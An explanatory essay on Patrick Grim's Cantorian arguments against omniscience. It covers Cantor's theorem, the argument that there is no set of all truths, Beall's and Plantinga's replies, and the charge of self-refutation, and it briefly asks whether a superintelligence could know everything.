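# Cantorian arguments against omniscience and the idea of a superintelligence that knows everything, including itself

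## What does "knowing everything" mean, and what did Cantor prove?

Omniscience is complete knowledge. Theists usually count it among the central attributes of God, together with unlimited power and perfect goodness. Much of the older debate concerns human freedom. If God believed eighty years ago that Jones would mow his lawn tomorrow, it is hard to see how Jones could do otherwise. A newer debate is about whether complete knowledge is possible at all. Patrick Grim argued in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988) that it is not, because there is no set of all truths for anyone to know. He relied on a theorem about the sizes of sets that the German mathematician Georg Cantor published in 1891.

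A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Some writers go further and describe it as knowing everything. Whether that makes sense depends, as it does for God, on what "everything" covers.

### Propositions, truths and omniscience

Philosophers usually take the objects of knowledge to be propositions. A proposition is what a speaker says with a sentence. In a standard example (used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions*, 1997), a German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who utters "Snow is white" use different sentences to express the same proposition. Propositions are also what people believe, doubt or know, and what is true or false. One kind of thing may not be able to fill all these roles. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Propositions*, suspected that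 the word "proposition" stands for a jumble of conflicting requirements. Most of the debate about omniscience proceeds as if one kind of thing can fill all the roles.

A truth is a true proposition, such as that 7 + 5 = 12. That snow is green is also a proposition, but a false one. Truths are not sentences, so there can be more truths than sentences. Any language with a finite alphabet and sentences of finite length has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers, so it would not be surprising if some truths had no sentence to express them. Grim wanted to show something stronger than this, and he noted that his argument works the same way for true propositions, or for facts, without mentioning language.

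Under the usual definition, an omniscient being is one that, for every proposition *p*, knows *p* whenever *p* is true. This already covers knowing which propositions are false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* points out, for every false proposition there is a true one, namely that the first is false, and the being knows that too. The definition also rules out false beliefs, provided that nobody can know a proposition while believing its denial.

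Grim built the ban on false beliefs into the definition itself. On his version, *x* is omniscient if and only if, for every proposition *p*:

- *p* is true if and only if *x* believes *p*; and
- *x* believes *p* if and only if *x* knows *p*.

The first line works in both directions, so *x* believes every truth and nothing else. The second line requires those beliefs to be knowledge, which rules out a being that believes all and only truths by luck. Grim added that his argument needs only the first line. A defender of omniscience therefore gains little from a better account of how God comes to know things, or of what turns a true belief into knowledge. If there is a problem, it lies in the words "for every proposition".

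Biblical texts ascribe vast knowledge to God, and the doctrine of providence, on which God directs each event according to a plan, gives a reason to think that God knows about each event. Neither obviously gives a reason to think that God knows every truth about, say, infinite collections. A better reason comes from the eleventh-century theologian Anselm. He described God as that than which nothing greater can be thought, and held that God is whatever it is better to be than not to be. If it is better to know than not to know, then the greatest possible being knows all that there is to know. This reasoning leads to a maximum of knowledge, and Cantor's theorem puts in question whether such a maximum can exist.

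### Sets, subsets and pairing

A set is a collection defined entirely by its members, so {a, b} and {b, a} are the same set. A set *B* is a subset of a set *A* if every member of *B* is also a member of *A*, so every set is a subset of itself. The empty set, written ∅, has no members. It is a subset of every set because it has no member that could fail to belong.

The power set of a set is the set of all its subsets. Take S = {a, b, c}. Its subsets are

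∅, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c},

which makes eight. To build a subset of S one answers yes or no for each member in turn, and three yes-or-no answers allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In general a set with *n* members has 2ⁿ subsets. A set of ten members has 1,024.

So arithmetic shows that a finite set always has more subsets than members. The same arithmetic doesn't work for an infinite set, because there is no whole number *n* to start from. Cantor needed a way to compare sizes without counting, and pairing provides one. The Open Logic Project's *The Size of Sets* explains it with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. A waiter can check that he has laid as many knives as plates without counting either. He puts one knife to the right of each plate, and if every plate has a knife and there are no other knives on the table, the numbers match. Two sets have the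 same size when their members can be paired so that each member of either set has exactly one partner in the other.

This test gives some odd results for infinite sets. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, even though the even numbers seem to be only half of them, because 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on. But matching each even number with itself leaves all the odd numbers without partners. With finite sets, one failed pairing shows that the sets differ in size. If the waiter runs out of plates while he still has knives, there are more knives. With infinite sets, one failed pairing doesn't show this, because another might succeed. To show that one infinite set is larger than another, a mathematician has to show that every possible pairing fails.

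### Cantor's theorem

Cantor proved that the power set of any set, which is the set of all its subsets, has more members than the set itself.

A set has at least as many subsets as members, because each member *x* can be paired with {*x*}, the subset containing only *x*. The following argument proves the harder part, that no way of pairing each member with one subset includes every subset.

1. Take any set A, and any pairing that gives each member *x* of A some subset of A as its partner. Write f(*x*) for the partner of *x*.
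2. Each member *x* either belongs to its own partner f(*x*) or does not.
3. Let D be the set of all members of A that do not belong to their own partners. Since all its members come from A, D is a subset of A.
4. Suppose that D were the partner of some member *d*. Then *d* would either belong to D or not. If *d* belongs to D, then *d* does not belong to its own partner, because that is the condition for being in D; but its partner is D, so *d* does not belong to D. If *d* does not belong to D, then *d* does not belong to its own partner, so it meets the condition and does belong to D. Both cases end in contradiction.
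5. So D is not the partner of anything. Since the pairing in step 1 could have been any pairing at all, every pairing leaves out some subset.

The set S = {a, b, c} illustrates the steps. We pair a with {a, b}, b with {c}, and c with the empty set. Each row of the table below shows a member and its partner, and the columns show which members that partner contains.

| Member and its partner | contains a? | contains b? | contains c? |
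|---|---|---|---|
| a, with {a, b} | **yes** | yes | no |
| b, with {c} | no | **no** | yes |
| c, with ∅ | no | no | **no** |

The entries in bold answer the question in step 2. The member a belongs to its own partner, but b and c do not belong to theirs, so D = {b, c}. D does not appear in the left-hand column, so the pairing misses it. This happens because D differs from each partner on at least the member paired with it. The member a is in {a, b} but not in D, b is in D but not in {c}, and c is in D but not in the empty set.

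Changing the pairing to include the missing subset always leaves out another one, because D depends on the pairing and changes with it. Suppose that a now has {b, c} as its partner, while b and c keep theirs. Then none of the three belongs to its own partner, so the new D is {a, b, c}, which the new pairing misses.

Counting is enough to show that three members cannot cover eight subsets, but the proof also works for infinite sets. Its five steps never count the members, go through them in order or reach a last one. They require only that each member has a definite partner, so that it is settled whether the member is in its partner. In an example from the Open Logic Project, 1 is paired with the set of all positive whole numbers, 2 with the even numbers, 3 with {1, 2, 5}, and 4 with all the numbers from 3 upwards. Then D leaves out 1 and 2, includes 3 and leaves out 4. However the pairing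 continues for 5, 6 and the rest, D differs from the partner of each number *n* on whether it contains *n*. The positive whole numbers therefore have more subsets than members, although both collections are infinite.

The same argument applies to the power set, so it has a larger power set of its own, and so on. Cantor concluded in *On an elementary question in set theory* that the sizes of sets have no maximum.

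Step 3, however, assumes that the members of A that meet a certain condition form a set. This is a basic principle of standard set theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Set Theory* explains, one can collect the members of a given set that meet a condition, but not always everything that meets it. Anyone who wants to challenge the theorem, or to keep it from applying to some especially large collection, will have to examine this step closely.

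### The diagonal pattern

The bold entries in the table, from the top left corner to the bottom right, are yes, no, no. Reversing each one gives no, yes, yes. The set that leaves out a and includes b and c is D again. Mathematicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument, after that line of entries.

Cantor first presented the argument with infinite rows of two letters, *m* and *w*. Given any list of such rows, he built a new row by going down the diagonal and swapping each letter for the other. The new row differs from the first row in its first letter, from the second in its second letter, and so on, so it is not on the list. He then gave the general version using functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Each such function describes a subset, with 1 meaning that an item is in the subset and 0 meaning that it is out.

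In general, a diagonal argument starts by pairing each item in a set with a collection of items from that set. It then defines a new collection that contains exactly the items that are not in their own partners. The new collection differs from each partner on whether it contains the item paired with that partner, so the pairing leaves it out. A grid with a marked diagonal can help readers picture the argument, but the proof does not depend on it.

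The pattern has long been used outside the theorem. Bertrand Russell was studying Cantor's proof in 1901 when he found the paradox that carries his name, according to LibreTexts' *Cantor's Theorem and Its Consequences*. If each set is its own partner, the left-out collection is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set exists, it is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Logicians had until then treated almost any describable collection as a set, and this contradiction meant they could no longer do so.

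### Why "everything" raises Cantor's question

If there were a set of absolutely everything, its subsets would be things too, so each of them would be one of its members. The set therefore could not have more subsets than members. But by Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members. So there is no set of everything, at least in standard set theory, and "everything" cannot simply be the name of the largest set.

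The argument needs one more step for truths, because a set of truths is not itself a truth. Grim supplied that step by finding a different truth for each set of truths. If he was right, "every truth" in the definition of omniscience has the same problem as "everything".

Grim disagreed with Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher who defends a version of Anselm's proof of God's existence, about whether knowledge has a maximum. Critics of the proof have long objected that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a greatest possible island. Plantinga replied that no such island is possible, because any island could be surpassed by one with, say, twice as many palm trees, just as for every number there is a greater one. He thought knowledge was different because it has an intrinsic maximum. Grim took up the comparison and answered that knowledge is like the numbers, because any body of knowledge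 leaves out some truth.

The same dispute arises over a machine if someone claims that it would know everything. The definition of superintelligence does not raise this problem by itself, because it only requires a machine to far exceed the best humans, and one body of knowledge can be vastly larger than another whether or not there is a largest one.

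## Why can there be no set of all truths?

Grim first published his argument in the journal *Analysis* in 1984 and restated it in 1988 as part of his case against omniscience. The 1988 paper also contains arguments that compare a knower to a formal system, which a defender of omniscience can resist by denying that God's knowledge is like any system. The argument about truths avoids this objection because it uses only truths, sets of truths and Cantor's theorem.

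### Grim's argument

Grim did not number his steps, and he left the third one implicit. Set out in full, the argument is this:

1. Suppose that there is a set T of all truths.
2. For each subset of T there is a truth about that subset. Pick any truth, such as that snow is white, and call it t₁. Each subset either contains t₁ or does not. So it is either true that t₁ is a member of the subset or true that t₁ is not a member of it.
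3. Different subsets give different truths.
4. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
5. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
6. So there are more truths than T has members, and T leaves some truth out.

This contradicts step 1, so there is no set of all truths.

We can call the truths in step 2 membership truths. Grim noted that the choice of t₁ doesn't matter, and that there are many other ways to find a truth for each subset.

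A small example shows how the membership truths outnumber the truths we start with. Let t₁ be the truth that snow is white and t₂ the truth that 7 + 5 = 12. The set {t₁, t₂} has four subsets, and each has its own membership truth.

| Subset | Membership truth |
|---|---|
| ∅ | t₁ is not a member of ∅ |
| {t₁} | t₁ is a member of {t₁} |
| {t₂} | t₁ is not a member of {t₂} |
| {t₁, t₂} | t₁ is a member of {t₁, t₂} |

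The truth t₁ is about snow and t₂ is about numbers, while the four new truths are about sets, so the original set contains none of the four. Adding them gives a set of six truths, which has 64 subsets and therefore 64 membership truths. The enlarged set contains only four of these.

Repeating this process without end and gathering all the resulting truths into one infinite set still leaves some truths out. That set contains a membership truth about each of its finite subsets, because every finite subset appears at some stage, but it contains none about its infinite subsets. One of these is the whole set, so the truth that t₁ belongs to the whole set is missing. Cantor's theorem rules out every other attempt of this kind, since it applies to sets of every size.

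### The contradiction without counting

Steps 4 to 6 compare the sizes of infinite collections, which makes it hard to see which truth is missing. A second version of the argument avoids the comparison. Lampert and Waldrop, in *Grim Variations*, take it from the philosopher Christopher Menzel, who pointed out how close Grim's argument is to one in an appendix to Russell's *The Principles of Mathematics*. It has three premises:

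- (i) There is a set S of all truths, and it contains nothing else.
- (ii) For every subset P of S there is a corresponding truth, which we can write p(P). An example is the truth that all members of P are true.
- (iii) If P and Q are different subsets, then p(P) and p(Q) are different truths.

Each corresponding truth either belongs to the subset it is about or does not. Let R be the set of those that do not. In symbols,

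R = {x ∈ S : for some P ⊆ S, x = p(P) and x ∉ P}.

The axiom of Separation guarantees that R exists, as it did for the left-out set in Cantor's proof. R is a subset of S, so by (ii) it has a corresponding truth p(R). Since S contains every truth, it contains p(R).

Suppose that p(R) is not in R. Then p(R) is a truth in S that corresponds to a subset, namely R, and does not belong to it. This is the condition for being in R, so p(R) is in R.

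So p(R) must be in R. But then it meets the condition, so there is some subset P such that p(R) = p(P) and p(R) is not in P. Since p(R) is in R but not in P, R and P are different sets. By (iii), p(R) and p(P) are then different truths, which contradicts p(R) = p(P). So if (ii) and (iii) are true, (i) is false.

If a set contains only some of the truths, the diagonal truth p(R) lies outside it and no contradiction follows. For example, let *a* be the truth that snow is white, let *b* be the truth that all members of {*a*} are true, and consider the set {*a*, *b*}. The truth *b* corresponds to {*a*} and does not belong to {*a*}, so it is in R. The truth *a* does not correspond to any subset, so it is not in R. R is therefore {*b*}, and the diagonal truth is that all members of {*b*} are true, which is neither *a* nor *b*.

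Anyone who wants to keep a set of all truths within standard set theory has to reject (ii) or (iii). Rejecting (ii) is difficult because it would mean that there are some truths about which nothing is true, not even that t₁ is among them or that it is not. The more natural premise to question is therefore (iii), that different subsets give different truths, which is also step 3 of Grim's argument.

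### Do different subsets give different truths?

In 1988 Grim wrote only that a truth corresponds to each subset. That would hold even if the same truth corresponded to every subset, and then step 4 would not follow. He made the stronger claim explicit elsewhere, writing of a "distinct" truth for each subset in *On Omniscience and a 'Set of All Truths'* and a "unique" one in *Problems with Omniscience*.

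Jc Beall (2000), in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, observed that critics had looked for flaws everywhere except in this premise. He drew on a familiar theory of propositions that has Robert Stalnaker as one of its chief defenders. In this theory, a proposition is a function that assigns either True or False to each possible world, that is, to each complete way things could be. The proposition that snow is white, for instance, assigns True to the worlds in which snow is white and False to the rest.

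This view is coarse-grained because it treats propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds as one proposition. Only one function assigns True to every world, so there is only one necessary truth. A set is defined by its members and could not have had different ones, so membership truths are necessary. They are therefore all the same truth. Grim was right that there is a truth for each subset, but Beall concluded that Grim had miscounted, because it is the same truth each time.

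In the small case above, t₂ (the truth that 7 + 5 = 12) is also necessary. So the four supposedly new truths are all identical to t₂, which was already in the set.

Lampert and Waldrop's example of a corresponding truth, that all members of P are true, needs separate treatment because it is often contingent, meaning that it could have been false. For example, whether all members of {t₁} are true depends on the colour of snow. But (iii) still fails on the coarse-grained view. All members of {t₁} are true in exactly the worlds where snow is white, and so are all members of {t₁, t₂}, because t₂ is true in every world. The two subsets therefore correspond to the same truth.

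Grim had a way of constructing contingent truths that might seem to answer Beall. Grim (1986), in *On Sets and Worlds*, joined each membership truth to some contingent truth *c*, and Beall discusses the case in which the membership truth is about *c* itself. For each subset *s* that contains *c*, this gives the truth

*c*, and *c* is a member of *s*.

For each subset *s* that does not contain *c*, the construction gives the truth that *c* and that *c* is not a member of *s*. Each of these combinations could have been false, because *c* could have been false, so none of them is the one necessary truth. But Beall pointed out that adding a necessary truth to *c* makes no difference to the worlds in which the whole is true. "Snow is white, and this truth is a member of {t₁}" is true in just the worlds in which snow is white. On the coarse-grained view, it is therefore the truth that snow is white,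 and so is every other combination built from that truth. The construction therefore yields only the truth it began with, however many subsets there are.

Beall's reply blocks the proof but does not establish that there is a set of all truths. On the view that propositions are functions from possible worlds to True or False, whether the truths form a set depends on whether the worlds do. If the worlds form a set, standard set theory supplies a set of all these functions, and the truths are the ones that assign True to the actual world.

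The coarse-grained view has serious drawbacks, as Beall acknowledged. If there is only one necessary truth, a child who knows that 7 + 5 = 12 also knows that there are infinitely many prime numbers. According to *The Problem of Metaphysical Omniscience*, David Lewis's version of the view implies that everyone knows the one necessary truth without finding anything out, which leaves no room for enquiry into matters that could not have been otherwise. Defenders can say that such enquiry is really about something contingent, such as our own concepts, but the paper expresses doubt that this works. Beall also mentioned that if propositions are the only things people believe and know, ordinary people know all the consequences of what they believe.

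A fine-grained view avoids these results by allowing two propositions to differ even though they are true in the same worlds. On this view, the child can know one truth about numbers and not another. The view also makes (iii) plausible, since someone can know that t₁ is a member of {t₁} without having considered the set {t₁, t₂}. But it does not block Grim's argument, and a related argument, the Russell–Myhill paradox, threatens some of the most popular fine-grained theories.

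The fine-grained view seems to fit omniscience better. Omniscience is defined by what a being knows, and the main reason for telling necessary truths apart is that someone can know one and not know another. A theist who relied on Beall's reply would also have to accept that God knows no more mathematics than the child does. Lampert and Waldrop nonetheless favour a solution close to Beall's.

### From "no set of all truths" to "no omniscient being"

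Grim's conclusion about omniscience needs one more premise, that the things an omniscient being knows would form a set of all truths. Given that premise, if there can be no such set, there can be no such being. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, accordingly divides the argument into two stages. Grim himself came to treat the stages differently, writing in *The Being That Knew Too Much* (2000) that the first seems to be established and presenting the second as a further step.

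The premise that omniscience requires a set of all truths is not part of its usual definition, which does not mention sets. When Alvin Plantinga debated the argument with Grim in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (1993), he first asked why knowing all truths should require a set of them, though he found it plausible that no such set exists. Lampert and Waldrop likewise say that the argument refutes the doctrine of omniscience to the extent that the doctrine implies a set of all the truths that God knows.

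The argument also does not provide an example of a truth that nobody could know. Every set of truths lacks at least one truth, but no truth is missing from every set, since each belongs at least to the set that contains it alone. So if the truths a being knows form a set, there is a truth that this being does not know, but another being might know it.

Grim defended the extra premise by limiting his claim. He held that omniscience is impossible "within any logic we have", because all the logic we have is a matter of systems and sets. He expected theists to reply that some future logic might allow a collection of all truths that is neither a set nor anything like one. He answered that one could defend circular squares in the same way, and that until someone produces the new logic, theists are only promising one. This comparison is fair only if omniscience requires a set. Being circular conflicts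 directly with being square, but knowing every truth conflicts with Cantor's theorem only if the known truths form a set.

### Smaller collections

Similar arguments apply to many collections besides the collection of all truths. Grim says in his 1986 paper that the necessary truths, the falsehoods and the propositions don't form sets either. The contingent truths also fail to form a set if his construction from *c* works, but Beall disputes that it does.

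The 1988 paper gives a general rule that the truths of a given type do not form a set if every truth about which of them belong to which sets is also of that type. Grim's example is metamathematics, the mathematical study of mathematical systems. If truths about which sets contain which metamathematical truths are themselves metamathematical, then there is no set of all metamathematical truths. The rule does not apply to truths about the weather, because a truth about which set contains one of them is not itself about the weather.

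For mathematics as a whole, a different construction joins mathematical truths with "and" to make longer ones. Grim asked whether this works for infinitely many truths. If it does, each subset of the mathematical truths gives a mathematical truth, the conjunction of its members, and there is no set of all mathematical truths.

### Possible worlds

Robert Adams and other philosophers have defined a possible world as a maximal consistent set of propositions. The members of such a set do not contradict one another, and adding any further proposition would produce a contradiction. The actual world is then the set of all truths. Since there is no such set, Grim concluded that in this sense of the term there is no actual world. He was denying that a single set of propositions could give a complete account of the universe, not that the universe exists.

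He saw a close connection with omniscience, because an omniscient being would know exactly what would hold in the actual world, so defined. The problem therefore also affects philosophers who have no interest in God but want to use such worlds to explain possibility and necessity.

Selmer Bringsjord gave an argument like Grim's against worlds of this kind, and Menzel replied in *On Set Theoretic Possible Worlds* (1986) that they can be kept only by giving up the power set axiom, which states that every set has a power set. Giving up the axiom does not avoid the later argument with R, because that argument does not use it. Menzel's proof by that method covered only the actual world, and *Possible Worlds and Paradoxes* attempts to extend it to all possible worlds.

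Another way out is to change the definition of a possible world. Plantinga defined it as a possible state of affairs that is maximal, meaning that it includes or rules out every state of affairs. Menzel proposed a set that entails, but need not contain, each proposition or its negation. That set could be much smaller, because a few propositions can entail a great many others. Grim was unsure whether these definitions escape his argument, since both still refer to all propositions or all states of affairs. A proof in *How (not) to construct worlds with responsibility* suggests that Plantinga's does not. It uses Russell's argument and some plausible assumptions about states of affairs to derive that none of them is both consistent and maximal. Bueno, Menzel and Zalta (2014), in *Worlds and Propositions Set Free*, trace the original problem to defining worlds with set theory.

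Beall's reply is of little use to someone who defines worlds as sets of propositions. It defines propositions as functions from worlds to True or False, so using both definitions together would be circular.

### Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* opens with the claim that the world is all that is the case. It goes on to describe the world as the totality of facts, determined by the facts and by their being all the facts. Grim held that these lines must be "dead wrong" because, by his argument, any set of facts leaves some fact out. He took this to mean that the universe itself is open and incomplete.

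Evan Conyers objected, in correspondence that Grim reports, that Wittgenstein uses "fact" in a technical sense. On this reading, neither 7 + 5 = 12 nor a truth about the members of a set counts as a fact, so Grim's argument produces no new facts and leaves the totality of facts in the *Tractatus* intact. Grim could instead use his construction from contingent truths, which combines the fact that snow is white with a claim about membership. But a reader who denies that there are facts about membership has little reason to accept that this combination is a further fact.

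## Does the argument need sets, and does it refute itself?

Plantinga began a series of letters with Grim by asking why knowing all truths should require a set of them. They edited and published the letters in 1993. Grim answered by restating the argument without sets. Plantinga then rejected one of its premises and added that if the argument were sound, nobody could state its conclusion.

### General claims without sets

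"Every proposition is either true or not true" is a claim about all propositions. Plantinga saw no reason why anyone who makes it must also believe in a set of all propositions. He likewise thought that God can know every truth without there being a set of the propositions God knows. Mathematicians also make claims about all sets, such as that every set has a well-ordering (an ordering in which each non-empty subset has a first member), although standard set theory has no set of all sets. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, gives this example and accepts Plantinga's logical point.

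Grim's first defence concerned the word "every". Logicians usually explain it using a domain, the set of things under discussion, so "everything is F" is true if every member of the domain is F. On this account, a claim about every proposition would need a set of all propositions as its domain, and Grim's argument rules out that set too.

Plantinga replied that this cannot explain what "every" means, because the explanation itself uses the phrase "every member". He also thought it gets general claims wrong by treating "All dogs are good-natured" as a list of claims, one for each dog that actually exists. If there had been a few more dogs, all vicious, every claim on the list could still have been true while the general claim was false. He would sooner give up the set-based account than the claim that every proposition is either true or not true. Grim was willing to consider these criticisms,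 but he thought his argument would work without sets anyway.

### Grim's argument with properties

Plantinga had suggested that general claims about truths might require a property that all truths have and nothing else has. Grim argued that any proposed property of this kind misses some truth:

1. Take any property T that is supposed to apply to all truths and nothing else. Call the things to which T does apply the t's.
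2. Consider every property that applies to at least one t, together with a property that applies to nothing.
3. Suppose that a pairing g gives each t one of these properties as its partner. Write g(t) for the partner of t.
4. Let D be the property of being a t to which g(t) does not apply.
5. If D were the partner of some t, then D would apply to that t exactly when it did not. So D is not the partner of any t.
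6. Every such pairing therefore leaves out a property, so there are more of these properties than t's.
7. For each of these properties there is a distinct truth, such as the truth that it is a property. So there are more truths than t's, and T does not apply to all truths.

For example, suppose that T applied only to t₁, the truth that snow is white, and t₂, the truth that 7 + 5 = 12. Suppose also that t₁ is paired with the property of being about numbers, and t₂ with the property of being necessarily true. D applies to t₁, because t₁ is not about numbers. D does not apply to t₂, because t₂ is necessarily true. D is therefore neither of the paired properties, since it differs from the first on t₁ and from the second on t₂.

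Plantinga objected that pairing and comparing sizes are notions from set theory. Grim answered that both can be defined using only relations. A pairing is a relation that links each thing with property P to exactly one thing with property Q, and never links two things with P to the same thing with Q. More things have Q than P if such a relation exists but none reaches everything with Q. Plantinga accepted that such definitions work.

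Beall's reply to the version with sets also works against step 7 of this argument. On the coarse-grained view, the truth that redness is a property and the truth that roundness is a property are the same truth, since both hold in every possible world.

David Boyer suggested to Grim another version that replaces sets of truths with angels. Suppose that God is omniscient and that there is a chorus of archangels. Each knows something, no two know exactly the same things, and each fails to know something that God knows. The chorus also includes an archangel who knows nothing, and God counts as an archangel too. God knows something about each of them, such as whether that archangel knows that seven is prime, so God knows at least as many things as there are archangels. But any pairing of the things God knows with archangels leaves out the archangel who knows exactly those things that their partners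 do not know. So there are more archangels than things God knows, which is a contradiction.

Some of the archangels in this version could not exist. Nobody can know that snow is white and grass is green without knowing that snow is white, so no archangel could know only the longer truth. Boyer's argument allows for this, because God would then know that such an archangel is impossible, but the argument then relies on counting beings that could not exist.

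### Does the diagonal property exist?

Plantinga chose to reject the premise that supplies D. It is a comprehension principle, which specifies which conditions pick out a property. Under this principle, for any property A and any way of pairing each thing that has A with a property, there is a property that applies to exactly those things that have A but lack the property paired with them.

Plantinga did not find this obvious, and he pointed out that it leads to a contradiction if some property applies to everything, as not being a married bachelor seems to. If A is that property and each thing is paired with itself, the principle yields the property of not applying to itself. Being a dog would have this property, since no property is a dog, and being a property would lack it, since it is itself a property. But the property of not applying to itself would apply to itself exactly when it did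 not, which is Russell's paradox with properties in place of sets. Plantinga concluded that he could more easily do without the principle than without claims about all propositions. Grim could instead keep the principle and reject properties that apply to everything.

Grim thought that Plantinga's formal wording made the principle look more doubtful than it is. Suppose we pair the things an omniscient being is supposed to know with smaller groups of those things. Some of them do not belong to the groups they are paired with. Describing them this way adds nothing to the things we started with. If they exist, there must be some truth about them, and an omniscient being would know it. Plantinga doubted that there is a proposition about just those things, because it would have to begin "for every proposition, if it meets the condition, then", and so would seem to be about every proposition. Grim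 replied that this reasoning leads to Russell's view that all propositions are about the whole universe. He added that he could use a different truth, such as the truth that precisely these things are propositions.

He also argued that the diagonal argument can be rebuilt if someone denies that D is a property and calls it only a condition, or a specification. We can then pair the t's with conditions. No t has as its partner the condition of being a t that does not satisfy its own partner, so there are more conditions than t's. For each condition there is a distinct truth, so there are again more truths than t's. Grim compared this with the Liar paradox. "This sentence is false" leads to contradiction whether we call it true or false. Someone who says that it is neither must still deal with "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is neither true nor false.

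How well this works depends on what conditions are. If they are phrases in an ordinary language, there are only countably many of them, so they cannot outnumber an infinite collection of t's. The diagonal phrase might belong to a richer language. If conditions are not linguistic, Plantinga can doubt that the diagonal condition exists, as he doubted the property. But he would then have to explain in some other way what the words "a t to which g(t) does not apply" pick out.

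Grim's other complaint was that Plantinga had no principle for deciding which diagonals to reject. Rejecting all of them would mean giving up much of mathematics, including Cantor's results about infinite sizes and the usual construction of the real numbers from fractions. Plantinga answered that his principle was to give up the proposition with the least intuitive support when several together lead to a contradiction. He admitted that this gives no general test, and that rejecting the diagonal has a drawback, because it seems the property should exist. Grim thought that judging case by case was "neither universal nor a genuine principle".

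Plantinga is right that people can reasonably reject a premise before they have a theory of where it goes wrong. But Grim showed that such a theory would have to be substantial. The disputed premise follows from a simple comprehension principle, that for any property, there is also the property of having it and meeting some further condition. The counterpart of this principle for sets is the axiom of Separation. In 1986 Grim had used Separation to argue against a set T of all truths, without assuming that T has a power set. Separation gives a subset C of T containing all truths about sets of truths, and the usual diagonal reasoning shows that C would be larger than T, although C is only part of T.

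So Plantinga has to restrict comprehension, as set theorists did after Russell's paradox. Grim expected that any adequate restriction would also rule out a property of all properties, though Quine's set theory New Foundations restricts comprehension and still has a set of all sets.

### Can anyone state the conclusion?

Plantinga's charge of self-refutation is clearest against Grim's related argument that no proposition is about all propositions. Suppose that P is about all propositions. Pair each proposition that P is about with a partner proposition, so that every proposition is the partner of at least one, for example by pairing each proposition with itself. Now take a proposition q that is about exactly those propositions whose partners are not about them. Since q is a proposition, it is the partner of some proposition r. Then q is about r exactly when q is not about r.

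The natural conclusion, that no proposition is about all propositions, is itself about all propositions, so if it is true, there is no such proposition. Grim had proposed putting phrases like "all propositions" in scare quotes. Plantinga replied that the resulting sentence either expresses a proposition or does not. If it does not, using it achieves nothing, and if it does, Grim should be able to state that proposition without the quotes. Grim also cannot claim that the sentence "Every proposition is either true or not true" expresses no proposition, because he would then be saying of every proposition that the sentence does not express it.

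Plantinga extended the charge from the conclusion to the premises. He called a proposition about all propositions universal, and argued as follows:

1. Suppose that some sound argument like Grim's, with true premises and valid reasoning, shows that there are no universal propositions.
2. At least one of its premises must be universal, or the conclusion would not follow.
3. If the conclusion is true, that premise does not exist.
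4. A premise that does not exist is not true, so the argument is not sound after all.

Grim called this proof "a beautiful and deep piece of work". It shows that the premises cannot all be true, but not which of them is false. But anyone who agrees that the premises exist has already agreed that there are universal propositions, and so has a reason to reject the premise about the diagonal. Grim could avoid this only by not asserting the premises himself.

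The charge of self-refutation is much weaker against the claim that there is no set of all truths. Lembke makes it here too, because the claim is about all sets, and on Grim's account of "every" nobody can say anything about all sets. But someone who rejects that account, as Plantinga did, can say without difficulty that no set contains every truth.

### The "logic bomb"

In the letters, Grim suggested concluding only that the concept of a proposition about all propositions is incoherent, like the concept of a round square. Plantinga answered that he could understand "incoherent" only as meaning that nothing could possibly fall under the concept. Here, that means no proposition could be about all propositions, which is again a claim about every proposition.

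Grim preferred not to draw a general conclusion. He would wait for someone to propose a particular property of all truths, a particular omniscient being or a particular universal proposition, and then show that it leaves something out. Plantinga objected that even the premises of such an argument would involve claims about all propositions. For example, one premise is that if the proposed proposition is universal, there is a pairing in which every proposition is a partner.

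In 2000 Grim wrote that he had "the gravest second thoughts" about the Cantorian argument because it might defeat itself, but he did not think this helped the case for omniscience. We can normally infer that an assumption is false if it leads to a contradiction. Grim held that we cannot do this when the same inconsistent concept appears in both the assumption and its denial. We therefore cannot use the contradiction to assert that no proposition is about all propositions. But we can still use the argument as a "logic bomb" against each new claim that some being is omniscient. In a note, Grim dismissed Plantinga's objection to the premises. He argued that defenders of omniscience already accept claims about all propositions, so they cannot object to premises that make such claims, and that their opponent can use those premises without accepting them.

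This is a fair reply, because we can show that someone's beliefs contradict one another without sharing them. But the argument works only against people who accept every premise. Plantinga rejected the diagonal construction, and Grim concedes in his note that this is a much better option for Plantinga.

Lembke concluded in 2012 that Plantinga had decisively refuted the argument. He thought that if the critic does not deny that there is a totality of truths, the theist can ask what is wrong with saying that God knows them all. This does not answer the argument, because people with contradictory beliefs have a problem whatever their critic believes. Lembke also said the argument relies on a set of all truths, but the version with properties does not mention one. His better objection was that the same method would refute the claim that all existing things exist.

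He also suggested that Grim had all but withdrawn the argument, because Rescher and Grim wrote in *Plenum Theory* that Cantor's theorem does not give sufficient grounds for calling a totality of all truths impossible. But they added that such totalities require restricting the law of excluded middle, which states that either a proposition or its negation is true. Grim had begun to explore what it would take to escape the argument, but as Lembke noticed, he still defended it in *Problems with Omniscience*, which cites the work with Rescher. Grim argued there that giving up classical logic to save omniscience would do more damage, even to theology, than giving up omniscience. The escape may not help theists much. Catterson argues that, on Rescher and Grim's theory, the claim that God knows every truth would be neither true nor false even if God existed, unless God's existence were a matter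 of logical or conceptual necessity.

### A problem for every general claim?

Plantinga insisted that the difficulty is not specific to omniscience. It arises equally for the claims that everything is identical to itself and that there are no married bachelors. It affects all absolute generality, meaning any claim about everything without restriction. Grim agreed that the problem was general, and accepted that laws of logic such as "every proposition is true or false" would have to be given up. Lembke found this unbelievable. He argued that on Grim's account, "There is no object with six legs" would not even be false. He added that atheists face the same problem as theists, because the claim that nothing is omniscient is also about everything.

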